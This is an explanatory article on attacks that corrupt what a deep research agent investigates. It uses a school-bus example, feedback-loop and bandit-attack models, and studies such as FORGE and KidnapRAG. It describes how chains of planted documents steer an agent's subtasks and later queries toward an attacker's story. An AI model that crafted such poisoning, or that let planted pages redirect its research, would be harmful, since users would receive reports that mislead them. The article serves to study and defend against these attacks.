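# Corrupting what a research agent investigates rather than what it reports

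## How a research agent decides what to look into next

A research agent is an AI system that plans, searches or experiments over many rounds and then writes up its findings. Developers call it a deep research agent when it works mainly by searching the web, and OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer one. The user enters a question and gets back a long report with citations. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a typical task takes about 80 search queries and a demanding one up to 160. Google expects most tasks to finish within 20 minutes and sets a limit of 60.

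A research agent makes many choices that don't appear in its report, such as which questions to ask, which pages to open and when to stop. If an outsider or a bias in the agent distorts those choices, the report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. People usually check a report by confirming that each cited page exists and supports the claim, so they can miss this problem.

### One run, step by step

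A school district in a cold region asks an agent whether to replace its diesel buses with a particular electric model. (The case and its figures are fictitious.) That question is the root query. A planner, which can be a separate model or a step in the agent's reasoning, splits it into subtasks, which are narrower questions that the agent sets itself: what the buses cost, what they save on fuel, whether their range covers the district's routes, and what grants exist. Google lets developers review and edit the plan before the search begins, but this option is off by default and can't cover questions that the agent adds later.

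The plan may already depend on something the agent has read. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against research agents, describes a planner that runs a first search and drafts its subtasks after seeing the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that draws up the plan, saves it to a separate memory in case the working text grows too long, and hands subtasks to subagents that search in parallel. The wording of a subtask matters a good deal. When early versions passed on an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

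The agent then writes search queries and opens some of the results, whose ranking it does not control. Anthropic's early agents had unintended habits at both steps. They often wrote long, over-specific queries that returned few results. Human testers noticed that they also consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce text to rank well in search) over more authoritative but lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Changing the prompts helped with both problems.

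The agent takes notes on the pages it opens. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences that includes an experiment, that most systems rely on the model's implicit sense of authority, consistency and timeliness to judge which pages to believe. The planner then uses the notes to decide whether to follow up a lead, switch perspective, dig further into one source, or stop. The district's agent might learn from a page on fuel savings that electricity prices vary by the hour, and add a subtask on overnight charging. In Pan and colleagues' model, the agent writes a sub-report on each subtask, and each sub-report can start a new cycle of planning and search.

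A research agent also decides when to stop. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent decides whether it has enough findings. Early versions tended to search too long, continuing when they had enough or looking online for sources that did not exist. Stopping too soon is harder to notice, because the finished report does not show which questions the agent never reached. Once the research loop ends, a separate citation agent matches the claims it receives to sources, and no part of the system looks for new questions to investigate.

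### When the question fixes the search

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the older and simpler way to let a language model draw on documents. The system fetches the passages most similar to the user's question, and the model answers from them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how retrieval systems became agents, describes what came next. Developers first let systems search several times, with each query building on earlier results, but they set the timing by crude rules, such as a search after every so many words. Later they let the model decide when to search, what to ask and how to weigh the results. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for scientists, reports that deep research agents have since converged on much the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

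A formula makes the difference from RAG exact. Pan and colleagues score a document *d* for a subtask *t* as

score(*d*, *t*) = α · BM25(*d*, *t*) + (1 − α) · cos(φ(*d*), φ(*t*))

BM25 is a standard measure of keyword match. The function φ turns a text into a vector, the cosine of two such vectors roughly measures how close the texts are in meaning, and α sets the balance between the two measures. The best-scoring documents go to the model that writes up the subtask. In plain RAG, *t* would be the user's question, which is fixed before the system reads anything. In a research agent, the planner writes *t* from the root query and the documents found by the first search, and the root query itself no longer appears in the score. Anyone who influences the early documents therefore also influences how later ones are scored, without having to tamper with the search engine.

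This dependence can weaken or strengthen an attack, as Luo and colleagues note. Many rounds of search dilute the effect of a single misleading page because the agent reads so much else, but if the page gets into the plan, the same rounds amplify its effect. Attacks on RAG usually assume that the attacker knows the question in advance. A research agent writes and rewrites its own queries, so an outsider can at best guess the topic.

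### A true report with a wrong conclusion

Suppose the district's report concludes that the bus can serve every route and that the district should buy it. The manufacturer rates the bus at 210 kilometres on a full charge, and the district's longest daily route is 150 kilometres. Two other districts cut their fuel bills by more than half after they switched, and a state grant covers a third of the price. Each of these facts matches the page it cites. But in hard frost the bus's range falls to about 120 kilometres, so it can't complete the longest route on a freezing January morning. No subtask covered winter, so the agent opened no page about it, and the report contains no sentence about winter range that a checker could mark as wrong.

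This is plan-level corruption, an influence that wrongly changes what the agent investigates next. Output-level corruption changes what the report states but leaves the choice of questions and sources alone. In the same case, the agent would ask about winter, open a page that gives 120 kilometres, and write 180. A reader who followed the citation would catch the error in a minute. If the agent never asks about winter, there is no citation to follow, and the reader has to think of winter unprompted. Google advises users to review the citations to verify the sources, which is sensible advice against output-level corruption but does little against plan-level corruption.

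The definition includes the word "wrongly" because a good researcher changes direction all the time, and an agent that never did so would be little better than RAG. The district's agent is right to turn from fuel savings to overnight charging because of something it read. So a change of plan is not evidence of corruption by itself, and one has to check whether the findings justified it. Luo and colleagues note that their field still lacks a formal definition of a hijacked research direction. Some cases also fit neither term neatly. For example, an agent may ask about winter, fetch the right page and then ignore it. Its questions were sound and its wording is accurate, but the report still lacks the fact about winter.

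Planning failures of this kind occur in commercial products. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the trajectories of deep research agents, meaning the full record of queries, pages opened, notes and decisions in each run. They broke each user's question into separate restrictions, such as "full-time" in a job search, and counted those that no step of the run addressed. The share ranged from 4.2% for OpenAI's agent to 28.5% for an open-source agent from Salesforce, with Google's and Perplexity's both between 18% and 19%. Steps that actively departed from what the user wanted were much rarer, under 4% for every agent scored, which suggests that plans go wrong mostly by omission.

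Those rates come from 100 questions that the researchers picked because agents tended to make mistakes on them, so agents should do better in everyday use. But the measure is lenient in that it covers only restrictions the user wrote down, and the school district never mentioned winter. The researchers left xAI's Grok out of the planning scores because its interface does not show its planning.

### Attacks, failures and four neighbouring terms

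The question about winter could be missing because of an attack or a failure. In an attack, someone plants material. A bus dealer, for example, might publish a guide called "What to ask before you buy" that gives sound advice on price and charging but leaves out the cold. In a failure, nobody plants anything. The first pages the agent happened to open described a district in a warm city, and its later questions followed that district's concerns. Both could lead to the same report, word for word. Luo and colleagues put failures on the same scale as attacks, on the grounds that the two cause the same harm and call for some of the same defences.

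Content farm owners write to attract search traffic and mislead research agents without intending to. Two techniques that target the agent's planner are closer to deliberate attacks. In trajectory hijacking, documents that the agent reads early steer its later subtasks. In agenda seeding, an invented criterion of comparison leads the agent to look it up.

The best-known attack is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may obey them as if its user had given them, which is why Google warns developers about files with hidden text. An attacker can corrupt a plan without prompt injection, because a research agent's job is to draw conclusions from what it reads. The dealer's guide contains no command for a filter to find.

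Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with what its user believes or wants to hear, against the evidence. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), when users simply stated an opinion, models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures whether a chatbot gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. This measure is closer to the concern here, since an answer can fail the test even if every statement in it is true.

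Anchoring means giving undue weight to what one saw first. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 in people, whose estimates shift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) lists several recent studies that find similar effects in language models. In research agents, the anchor can be a page. Zhan and colleagues found that agents drew disproportionately on what they had retrieved early.

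Agenda drift occurs when an investigation gradually moves away from the root query and the evidence found does not justify the move. *BOUND* (2026), a paper on training search agents to stay on course, gives the example of an agent that should connect a physicist's university studies with a certain city but instead reads about the history of the photoelectric effect. Each query looks reasonable compared with the one before it. Vague wording can be enough to start the drift because, as *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (2026) explains, vague sub-queries return literature that is related to the topic but doesn't help answer the question.

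Sycophancy, anchoring and drift can occur without an attacker. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) catalogues errors from real trajectories in which nobody planted documents. Its explanations for these errors include misread constraints, a drifting range of candidates and premature commitment to an answer.

### How little security research reaches the plan

Luo and colleagues also counted how many studies involved each stage of the research process. They searched security and AI venues and preprints from January 2023 to September 2026 for studies of systems that search the web and answer from what they find, and kept the 34 that had empirical results and an explicit threat model or security goal. A study could involve more than one stage. Evidence integration, where the agent decides what to believe, came up in 19 studies (55.9%), retrieval and report writing in 17 each (50%),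 and planning in 9 (26.5%).

By the team's coding, only five of the nine studies concern the integrity of evidence and conclusions. Three others deal with agents that produce harmful content, and one with private information leaking through search queries. No study looked at promoting a product by influencing the agent's questions. This gap led Luo and colleagues to test agenda seeding.

They also sorted the studies by what the attacker can do:

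| Level | Attacker's power | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None; the agent fails unaided | References the agent made up | 1 |
| C1 | Publish web pages | A page written so that AI systems will recommend a product | 23 |
| C2 | Edit existing pages on other people's sites | A forum comment or wiki entry | 3 |
| C3 | Insert entries into search results | An advertising slot, a malicious search tool | 2 |
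| C4 | Send requests to the agent | A harmful request dressed up as academic research | 5 |
| C5 | Watch the agent's queries or traffic | A search provider that infers what a company is working on | 2 |
| C6 | Control services the agent relies on | A search interface, a web crawler, a subagent | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 34 because two studies appear at two levels. Only one study appears at C0, mostly because the search required a threat model or security goal, which excluded most work on agents that go astray on their own. The count leaves out a number of such studies, including Zhan and colleagues'.

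None of the 34 studies poisoned a commercial deep research product all the way from planted page to finished report. One obstacle is ethical, since pages planted on the live web would reach real users. The WARP study ran its attack in full on open-source agents, but for OpenAI's and Google's products it only analysed which pages the agents retrieved and cited. Nineteen of the studies used simulated or offline document collections. Success rates for attacks on planning therefore come from small, controlled settings, and it is unknown how well they apply to products that run 80 or 160 queries against the open web.

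## Formal models of how steering the questions changes the answer

A research agent plans its later searches from what it has already read, so planted pages can gain influence from one round to the next. The size of this gain can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose an attacker has planted pages on one theme, and a share *x* of the agent's subtasks follows that theme. Searches on those subtasks return 70% planted pages, because the attacker wrote the pages to match them. Searches on all other subtasks return 10%. The agent plans its next round from what it has just read, so the next *x* equals the share of planted pages in that reading. (The percentages are invented for illustration.) This gives

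*x*(next) = 0.7*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.1 + 0.6*x*

If an agent starts with a clean plan (*x* = 0), 10% of the pages it reads in the first round are planted. A tenth of its subtasks then follow the theme, so the planted share rises to 16% in the second round and 19.6% in the third, and approaches 25% in later rounds. If the agent keeps to its original plan, the share stays at 10% however long it searches.

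If *a* is the planted share on the attacker's theme and *b* the planted share elsewhere, the limit is

*x** = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

The distance to the limit shrinks by the factor *a* − *b* each round, here 0.6, so most of the rise comes early. When *a* is close to 1, even a very small *b* can produce a high limit. With *a* = 95% and *b* = 2%, the limit is about 29%, or 14 times what would be read under a fixed plan. If *b* is zero, a clean plan stays clean, and even a plan corrupted at the start slowly recovers.

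The formula can also be used to compare defences. Halving *b* to 5%, for instance by filtering search results, lowers the limit from 25% to about 14%. The limit falls by exactly the same amount if the search results are left alone but only half of the planted share carries over into the next plan. Root-query anchoring, which ties each new subtask back to the user's question, aims to reduce this carry-over.

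The model omits several limits on the attacker's influence. It assumes an unlimited supply of planted pages, but five planted pages can't make up 70% of a hundred. It also ignores the agent's judgement, though an agent that cross-checks the theme and drops it would break the loop. Nor does it account for the root query's influence on new subtasks, or for the fact that a finished subtask rarely needs repeating. The model can also understate the attacker's influence, because one striking page can prompt several subtasks and so matter more than its share of the reading. Finally, the equation doesn't distinguish good pages from bad ones. If "planted" is replaced with "useful", it describes an agent that rightly follows a good lead.

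When Pan and colleagues let an agent run for more cycles of planning and search, the weighted share of claims in its report that matched the attacker's narrative stayed between 13% and 16%, with no steady rise. This result doesn't support the idea that every extra round makes contamination worse. However, it doesn't test the formal model directly, because it measures the finished report rather than the pages the agent read.

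### Controlling a learner by altering its feedback

A better-developed theory concerns multi-armed bandits, a family of problems named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward with an average the learner doesn't know. The goal is to choose the best option most of the time, but the learner has to try the others occasionally in case it has misjudged them.

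*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker who sees each of the learner's choices and rewards, and can change a reward before the learner receives it. Like the learner, the attacker doesn't know each option's true average reward. The attacker tries to make the learner choose a particular inferior option in all but a share of rounds that approaches zero over time. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the total size of the changes to the rewards.

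This is provably possible against two standard learners, with effort that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that logarithm. One learner, ε-greedy, usually picks the option with the best average so far and occasionally picks at random. The other, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to the average of each option it has seldom tried and picks the option with the highest total.

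The attack requires little manipulation because the attacker leaves the target option alone. Whenever the learner tries a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring the rival's observed average below the target's, with a safety margin. The learner then rarely tries that rival again, so the attacker rarely has to act. Raising the target's rewards would also work, but the attacker would have to do so in almost every round. In one simulation of 10,000 rounds, an ε-greedy learner chose the inferior option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. Against UCB, the attacker made a large change near the beginning and needed to change very little afterwards.

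Later results make the attacker look stronger still. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the effort an attack requires to the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020), the attacker leaves the rewards alone and swaps the learner's choice for another, again with logarithmic effort. In a research agent, that would resemble a search tool that quietly runs a different query. Liu and Lai also give a defence, but it requires an upper limit on the attacker's total effort, and nobody can state such a limit for the open web.

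How much of this carries over to web research depends on the assumptions, most of which fail.

| The theorem of Jun and colleagues assumes | In web research |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of options | The agent invents subtasks as it reads |
| The same average reward every time | A second search on a subtask usually finds less that is new |
| An attacker who sees every choice and can alter every result | Most attackers can only publish pages, and don't know the queries |
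| Numerical rewards that the attacker can lower without limit | The agent judges from text whether a search was worthwhile, and an extreme page may look suspicious |
| A learner that follows ε-greedy or UCB | The agent brings prior knowledge and follows no fixed rule for revisiting options |
| Very many rounds | A demanding task takes up to about 160 queries |

The attack's logarithmic cost is mainly an advantage over long runs. If the attacker's safety margin equals the noise in the rewards, the proven bound for UCB allows the agent to choose each rival about 41 times in 80 rounds. With two rivals, that already exceeds 80 choices, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A larger margin improves the guarantee, and the simulated attacks did far better than the bound. The attacker in the theorem has access most like that of someone who controls the agent's search interface.

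The failure of one assumption may help the attacker. A bandit learner keeps returning to neglected options, so the attacker has to keep interfering, whereas a research agent that drops a question may never return to it. In the school district's case, a single page assuring readers that modern batteries cope well with winter could be enough to make the agent stop investigating winter performance. So although the theorem doesn't apply, its reasoning suggests that an attacker may do better by making one awkward question look unpromising than by promoting a favoured conclusion at every step.

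### Funding the convenient method

The bandit attacker has to falsify the feedback, but philosophers of science have described how a whole research community can go wrong even when every study is honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so around 1980 some cardiologists expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to save lives. Researchers could test such a drug by counting irregular beats, which took days or weeks, or by counting deaths, which took years and cost far more.

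Drug companies funded researchers who already preferred to judge heart drugs by counting irregular heartbeats, so they did not need to change anyone's views. With that money the researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the default even for colleagues without industry funding. One of them, Robert Winkle, lost his contracts after he noticed a potential for deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests. In 1989 a randomized trial showed that the drugs sharply increased the risk of death. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

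Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers whom money can't influence, so that a sceptic couldn't attribute the results to unconscious bias from funding. Each researcher updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Treatment A works in 50% of cases and treatment B in 45%, but every researcher has a method that makes each treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. Industry pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes B look more than three percentage points better than it is. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one.

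Industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants made it less likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, funding had no such effect because industry had no differences in method to select for. An independent funder that rewarded productivity made matters worse, since industry's money had already made the researchers it favoured productive. The community did much better when the independent funder ignored trials that industry had paid for.

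Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that industry can't know each researcher's bias in advance. In their simulation of 100 scientists, industry learns by trial and error which ones produce results it likes. Industry could still move the consensus to the wrong conclusion, and more easily when methods were more diverse. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made the consensus harder to move.

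For research agents, the equivalent of funding is the supply of pages. A bus manufacturer could pay for many accurate range tests, all in mild weather. A search for the bus's range would return mostly those tests, and an agent that judges merit by the number and prominence of sources would behave like the funder that rewarded productivity. In the simulation, however, selection works through the turnover of researchers. An agent's run lasts minutes, so the selection would have to happen on the web before the run begins.

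### Sharing only the convenient results

An interested party can also mislead people without paying for any research. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how US tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer from the 1950s on. In its simulations, a group of scientists tests whether a new treatment is better than an old one that works half the time. Policy makers do no research but hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results that favour the worse treatment. For a wide range of settings, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

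The propagandist relies on studies that mislead by chance. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has 10 patients. About 26% of the studies will then show fewer than five successes, so 20 scientists who all test the treatment will produce about five misleading results per round. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one study in a thousand would be misleading, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to share. Policy makers who consulted more scientists were harder to deceive. But if they consulted a fixed number, enlarging the scientific community often made them easier to deceive, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

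Weatherall and colleagues describe the average change in a policy maker's confidence in the truth, *B*, as a tug of war:

*B*(next) = *Y*(propagandist) × *Y*(scientists) × *B*

The scientists' factor is always above 1 and the propagandist's is always below 1. A longer scientific debate moves the policy makers further from the truth if the product of the two factors is below 1, and closer to it if the product is above 1. Extra rounds of search by a research agent may likewise help or harm, depending on which side's evidence is stronger overall.

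Even a well-meaning intermediary can have a similar effect. When a simulated journalist reported one result for each side in every round, the policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. Balanced reporting never made them more accurate. A user who asks a research agent to cover both sides equally may cause the same distortion.

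These policy makers treat a selected sample as if it were complete, and they never choose what to ask. The model therefore doesn't cover how a selected sample could also shape the subtasks that a research agent chooses next.

A historical example from the same paper comes closer to plan-level corruption. The tobacco industry's research body supported Wilhelm Hueper, a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who established that asbestos causes lung cancer. His methods were sound and his conclusion was true, but his work was useful to the tobacco companies because it drew attention to another cause of the disease.

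### When is a change of direction justified?

Nobody could have called asbestos irrelevant to lung cancer, which is why it is hard to say in general when an investigation has gone off course. An obvious test is to compare each new query with the root query. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper that applies the theory of control systems to AI agents, propose to flag a query *q* as drift when

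sim(*q*, *Q*) < δ

where *Q* is the original question, sim is a measure of similarity and δ is a threshold.

This test can reject useful queries and accept misleading ones. "Lithium battery capacity at −20 °C" has little in common with a question about replacing diesel school buses, but the district's agent needed that query. "Why school districts love this electric bus" is very similar to the root query but may lead only to advertising. Luo and colleagues list the first kind of mistake as a known weakness of query anchoring. They do not see fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted as a solution. Doing so can protect actions such as sending the report, but not the direction of the research.

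Wang and colleagues therefore add a second level. They distinguish "evidence-driven reformulation", in which accumulated evidence shows that the original question was badly posed, from "drift-driven degeneration", in which the new question merely fits the search already under way. In their example of drift, an agent meant to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models takes a series of sensible steps and ends up reading about benchmarks for prompt writing. They propose reminding the agent of the original question at regular intervals. If its queries kept straying, it would have to justify a revised question with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it.

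The paper reports no experiments, but one can try the distinction on cases. It works fairly well on the example about reasoning, where the agent would have no evidence to offer because nothing it read showed that the theoretical question was badly posed. The weak point is that the agent writes its own justification, and by then, as Wang and colleagues observe, the diluted goal has become normal in its working text. A person or a separate model could judge more independently, but would have to read much of the trajectory.

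The definition is too narrow for everyday changes of plan. The district's agent was right to look into overnight charging, even though nothing was wrong with the original question. A wider rule would accept a new subtask if something the agent found makes the subtask likely to affect the answer to the root query. Overnight charging and winter range both pass this test.

Planted material can pass this test too. If the agent reads a forged report of brake failures on steep roads, it has an excellent reason to look into brakes. Its reasoning is sound, and the trajectory won't reveal that the report is false. Root-query anchoring failed for a related reason when Luo and colleagues tested it against an invented criterion of comparison. Checking that each page is genuine would help against forgery but not against the selective use of real pages, such as the mild-weather range tests, which are all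 genuine.

One could instead rerun the planning step without the page that prompted the change and see whether other sources lead to the same subtask. This is practical, though computationally intensive, and would expose a lone planted page. But it would also flag the first honest report of a real hazard and miss several coordinated pages, so its result is best treated as a reason to look more closely.

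Wang and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell a legitimate new question from drift in research. A coding agent can run tests and learn at once whether a change worked, but a research agent gets sparse and late feedback, so it has less information for making that judgement.

All of these tests also depend on the agent changing direction, and the district's agent never did so suspiciously. Someone could notice that winter was missing only by comparing the plan with an independent list of what a competent investigation should cover.

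## Poisoned documents that rewrite an agent's list of subtasks

Pan and colleagues built FORGE, an attack that shares its paper's name, to test whether planted documents can change the subtasks a research agent sets itself. The attacker wants a false or misleading story to appear in the agent's report and can place up to five documents where the agent may find them. The attacker can't see the model's weights, its instructions, the search system's settings or the user's question. In practice, the attacker must at least know the topic, because the researchers prepared a separate story and set of documents for each of their 25 test questions.

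### Five documents, one argument

An agent can easily discount a page that merely asserts something false if other pages disagree with it. FORGE therefore builds an argument at two levels. Within each document, plausible steps lead from an uncontroversial premise to the main claim, so the claim reads like a conclusion. Across the set, each document after the first uses earlier conclusions as premises, and the last one concludes with the attacker's story. When an agent retrieves several of these documents, they look like independent sources that agree.

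Suppose the maker of the electric bus wants the school district to stop worrying about winter. Its first document correctly states that cold weather shortens the range of electric vehicles. The next ones argue that driving style also affects range, especially in the cold. The last concludes that winter range depends mainly on driver training.

If the planted documents rank high in the planner's first search, the planner may add a subtask on how much range can be recovered through driver training. The search for that subtask returns more of the planted documents, and their claims pass through the sub-report into the final report. One such subtask can be enough to contaminate the report.

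The researchers tested the attack mainly on GPT Researcher, an open-source agent. According to GPT Researcher's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025), the agent turns the user's question into several search queries, each with a stated goal. After reading the results, it proposes follow-up questions and uses them, along with the previous goal, to start the next round. The published code does not repeat the user's original question at this point. By default, the agent begins with four queries and follows each with two more, so an attacker who captures one first-round query can influence three of the twelve.

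In one run, the user asked about the current state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker's story was that mainstream magnetic fusion had failed and that sonofusion, which uses sound waves, was taking over. The planner created a subtask on sonofusion. Over the whole run, 77% of the subtasks followed the attacker's story, and 86% of the retrieved documents were planted. This attack was unusually successful compared with the averages below.

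### Scoring a contaminated report

Pan and colleagues devised a score called PRISM to measure how much of a report the attacker's story takes up, since a simple success rate would only record whether the story appears. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and 10 from each planted document. It sorts the report's claims into five types and decides whether each one matches any claim in the planted documents. The types have weights from 4, for claims that a reader can check most easily, to 8, for those that shape how the reader sees the whole topic.

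An invented report with only five claims shows how the score works:

| Type | Weight | Claim in the report | Matches a planted document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | The bus has 48 seats | No |
| Prescriptive (what to do) | 5 | The district should apply for the state grant | No |
| Evaluative (how good something is) | 6 | The bus is more comfortable than the diesel model | No |
| Causal | 7 | Poor driving causes most of the range loss in winter | Yes |
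| Framing (how to see the topic) | 8 | Winter range is a training problem | Yes |

PRISM divides the weight of the matching claims by the weight of all claims:

PRISM = (7 + 8) / (4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8) = 15/30 = 50%

Without weights, the score would be two claims out of five, or 40%. If the factual and prescriptive claims had matched instead, PRISM would be 9/30, or 30%.

The researchers chose the weights themselves. They cite evidence that people keep relying on causal claims even after a correction, but did not test how much each type of claim influences readers. The main trends held under five other weightings, including one that counted all claims equally. Seven models scored the same ten runs at between 23.8% and 28.2%, so differences of a few points between studies with different evaluators would mean little.

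Human annotators agreed with the model on 94.7% of 300 decisions about whether the attacker's story had influenced a claim. In a separate check of claim types, they confirmed 84.5% of the 103 claims that the model had labelled causal.

PRISM measures how closely a report agrees with the planted documents, and a report can agree with them and still be true. For example, a report that correctly said cold weather shortens a bus's range would match the manufacturer's first document. The score also doesn't show whether a reader would reach the wrong answer.

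### How much of the report the attack reached

The researchers tried two settings. In the local setting, the attacker controls the agent's own document store, and the planted documents face no competition. In the network setting, a real web search supplies pages for each subtask. The researchers added the planted documents to these pages, ranked them all by keyword match and similarity of meaning, and kept only as many documents as the search had returned, so a planted document could get in only by displacing a real page.

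In the network setting, PRISM averaged 26.4% over the 25 questions with five planted documents. The paper's results by category imply averages of 12.6% with one document and 23.6% with three. In the local setting, PRISM averaged 24.6% with two documents and only 28.0% with five. Competition from real pages therefore mainly increased the number of documents the attacker needed. Some of the rise may come from how the score is calculated, because each extra document adds ten claims that the report could match.

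Scores varied widely by question type. In the network setting with five documents, forecasts of trends scored 35.1%, factual surveys 33.5%, and comparisons of methods only 14.2%. Pan and colleagues suggest that there are few firm facts to contradict a causal story in a forecast, whereas a comparison requires the report to weigh one option against another.

However, the low score for comparisons is partly due to the weights. In those reports, 38.3% of the factual claims matched planted documents, slightly more than in any other category, but only 3.3% of the framing claims did. The averages are also rough, since each category contained just five questions. Historical questions scored higher when the planted documents competed with real pages (30.9%) than when they didn't (23.3%), which probably reflects chance.

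Extra rounds of research changed the kind of contamination but did not steadily raise the score. After two rounds, a report on industrial policy called market neutrality a myth and a strategic vulnerability, which a reader could recognize as a point of view. After four rounds, a report on the same question stated that a government policy led to 250% more patents per worker. The figure came from the attacker's story, but it looked like a research finding, and anyone who checked the citation would have found it on the cited page. PRISM gives a factual claim half the weight of a framing claim, so during such a shift the score could stay steady while the number of contaminated claims grew.

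Pan and colleagues also compared FORGE with two earlier attacks designed for systems that answer a single factual question. PoisonedRAG writes passages to rank highly for that question, and AuthChain adds signs of authority. The comparison included two reduced versions of FORGE as well, to show what each level of the argument contributed. Apart from PRISM, the figures give the share of claims of each type that matched planted documents:

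| Attack, with five documents | PRISM | Factual | Causal | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 23.0% | 11.2% | 42.8% | 28.2% |
| AuthChain | 18.8% | 5.8% | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| FORGE without reasoning or links between documents | 20.6% | 21.2% | 17.8% | 33.7% |
| FORGE with reasoning but no links | 27.9% | 37.8% | 29.9% | 28.4% |
| Full FORGE | 38.5% | 37.7% | 44.5% | 49.5% |

Adding reasoning within the documents raised PRISM by 7.3 points, and linking the documents raised it by another 10.6. The gain from linking came from causal and framing claims, as one would expect if the documents together supply an explanation that none of them supplies alone. Linking did not change the share of factual claims that matched. But PoisonedRAG did almost as well as FORGE on causal claims, so coordinating documents isn't the only way to plant them.

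This comparison used only ten of the 25 questions, and FORGE averaged 38.5% on those ten, compared with 26.4% on all 25. If the scores come from the same runs, it averaged only about 18% on the other fifteen. The table is therefore better evidence of how the attacks rank than of how much of a typical report they would contaminate.

### Swapping the subtask lists

None of these results shows that the corrupted plan itself contributed to the damage. With a single planted document in the network setting, 21.7% of the agent's subquestions and 19.5% of its notes followed the attacker's claims. As the researchers added documents, contamination of searches, subquestions and notes mostly rose together. The plan might have caused the damage by steering the searches, or the agent might have read more planted text under every subtask.

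Pan and colleagues separated the two with a transplant. They took the subtask lists from normal runs with one planted document and from runs with five. Then they held each list fixed and ran the searches again, once with one planted document available and once with five. The average PRISM scores over all 25 questions were:

| Subtask list taken from a run with | One document available in the searches | Five documents available |
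|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Making five times as many planted documents available had no effect with the weakly poisoned list. The heavily poisoned list raised the score by 8.7 points with only one planted document available, and by another 6.7 points with five.

The whole rise from the top left cell to the bottom right is 15.4 points. It can be divided as follows:

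- changing only the list: 22.8 − 14.1 = 8.7 points
- changing only the number of documents: 14.1 − 14.1 = 0 points
- the interaction, meaning the extra rise when both change: 15.4 − 8.7 − 0 = 6.7 points

So the list alone accounts for 56% of the rise, and the other 44% appears only when the agent has both the heavily poisoned list and the extra documents. A plausible explanation is that planted documents have little effect unless a subtask leads the agent to search for them. In the bus example, a page on driver training would rarely come up in a search for purchase prices.

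This is the best direct evidence that corrupting a plan can do more harm than adding bad pages to the agent's reading. But the experiment does not show how the list has its effect. The list determines what the agent searches for, and the model that writes the report also reads it. A subtask such as "How much winter range can driver training recover?" presupposes that training is the remedy, and the model might repeat that assumption even if the search found no planted page. Running the heavily poisoned list with no planted documents would test this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

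The experiment also has no condition with a clean list. The weakly poisoned list came from agents that had already read a planted document, so the experiment doesn't show how five documents would affect an agent with an untouched plan. Studying a different attack, Luo and colleagues found that planted pages can sometimes change the conclusion even when the plan hasn't been hijacked.

The two lists differ in more than how heavily they are poisoned. In the study's normal procedure, an agent with one planted document sees only the opening step of the argument, while an agent with five can also see the conclusion. Across normal runs, 21.7% of subquestions followed the attacker's claims with one document and 29.6% with five, a modest difference. The content of the subquestions may therefore have mattered more than how many of them were on the attacker's theme.

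The paper gives no margins of error for the four scores, but two of them can be roughly checked against the same conditions in the main experiment, where the results were 12.6% instead of 14.1% and 26.4% instead of 29.5%. The 8.7-point effect is well above these differences. The interaction is less certain because it combines the errors of all four scores. Three planted documents gave an average of 23.6% in the main experiment but only 13% to 16% in the runs that varied the number of rounds, a larger discrepancy that remains unexplained.

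### Leading an agent from one query to the next

Some agents don't make a list of subtasks but choose each query after reading the results of the last one. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attacks these agents with a chain of three kinds of documents. A bait document appears in the search results for the user's question and leads the agent to search for a topic the attacker has invented. Because no honest page covers that topic, the attacker's documents face no competition in the next search. Link documents keep the agent on this path for up to four more queries, and the final document supplies the attacker's answer.

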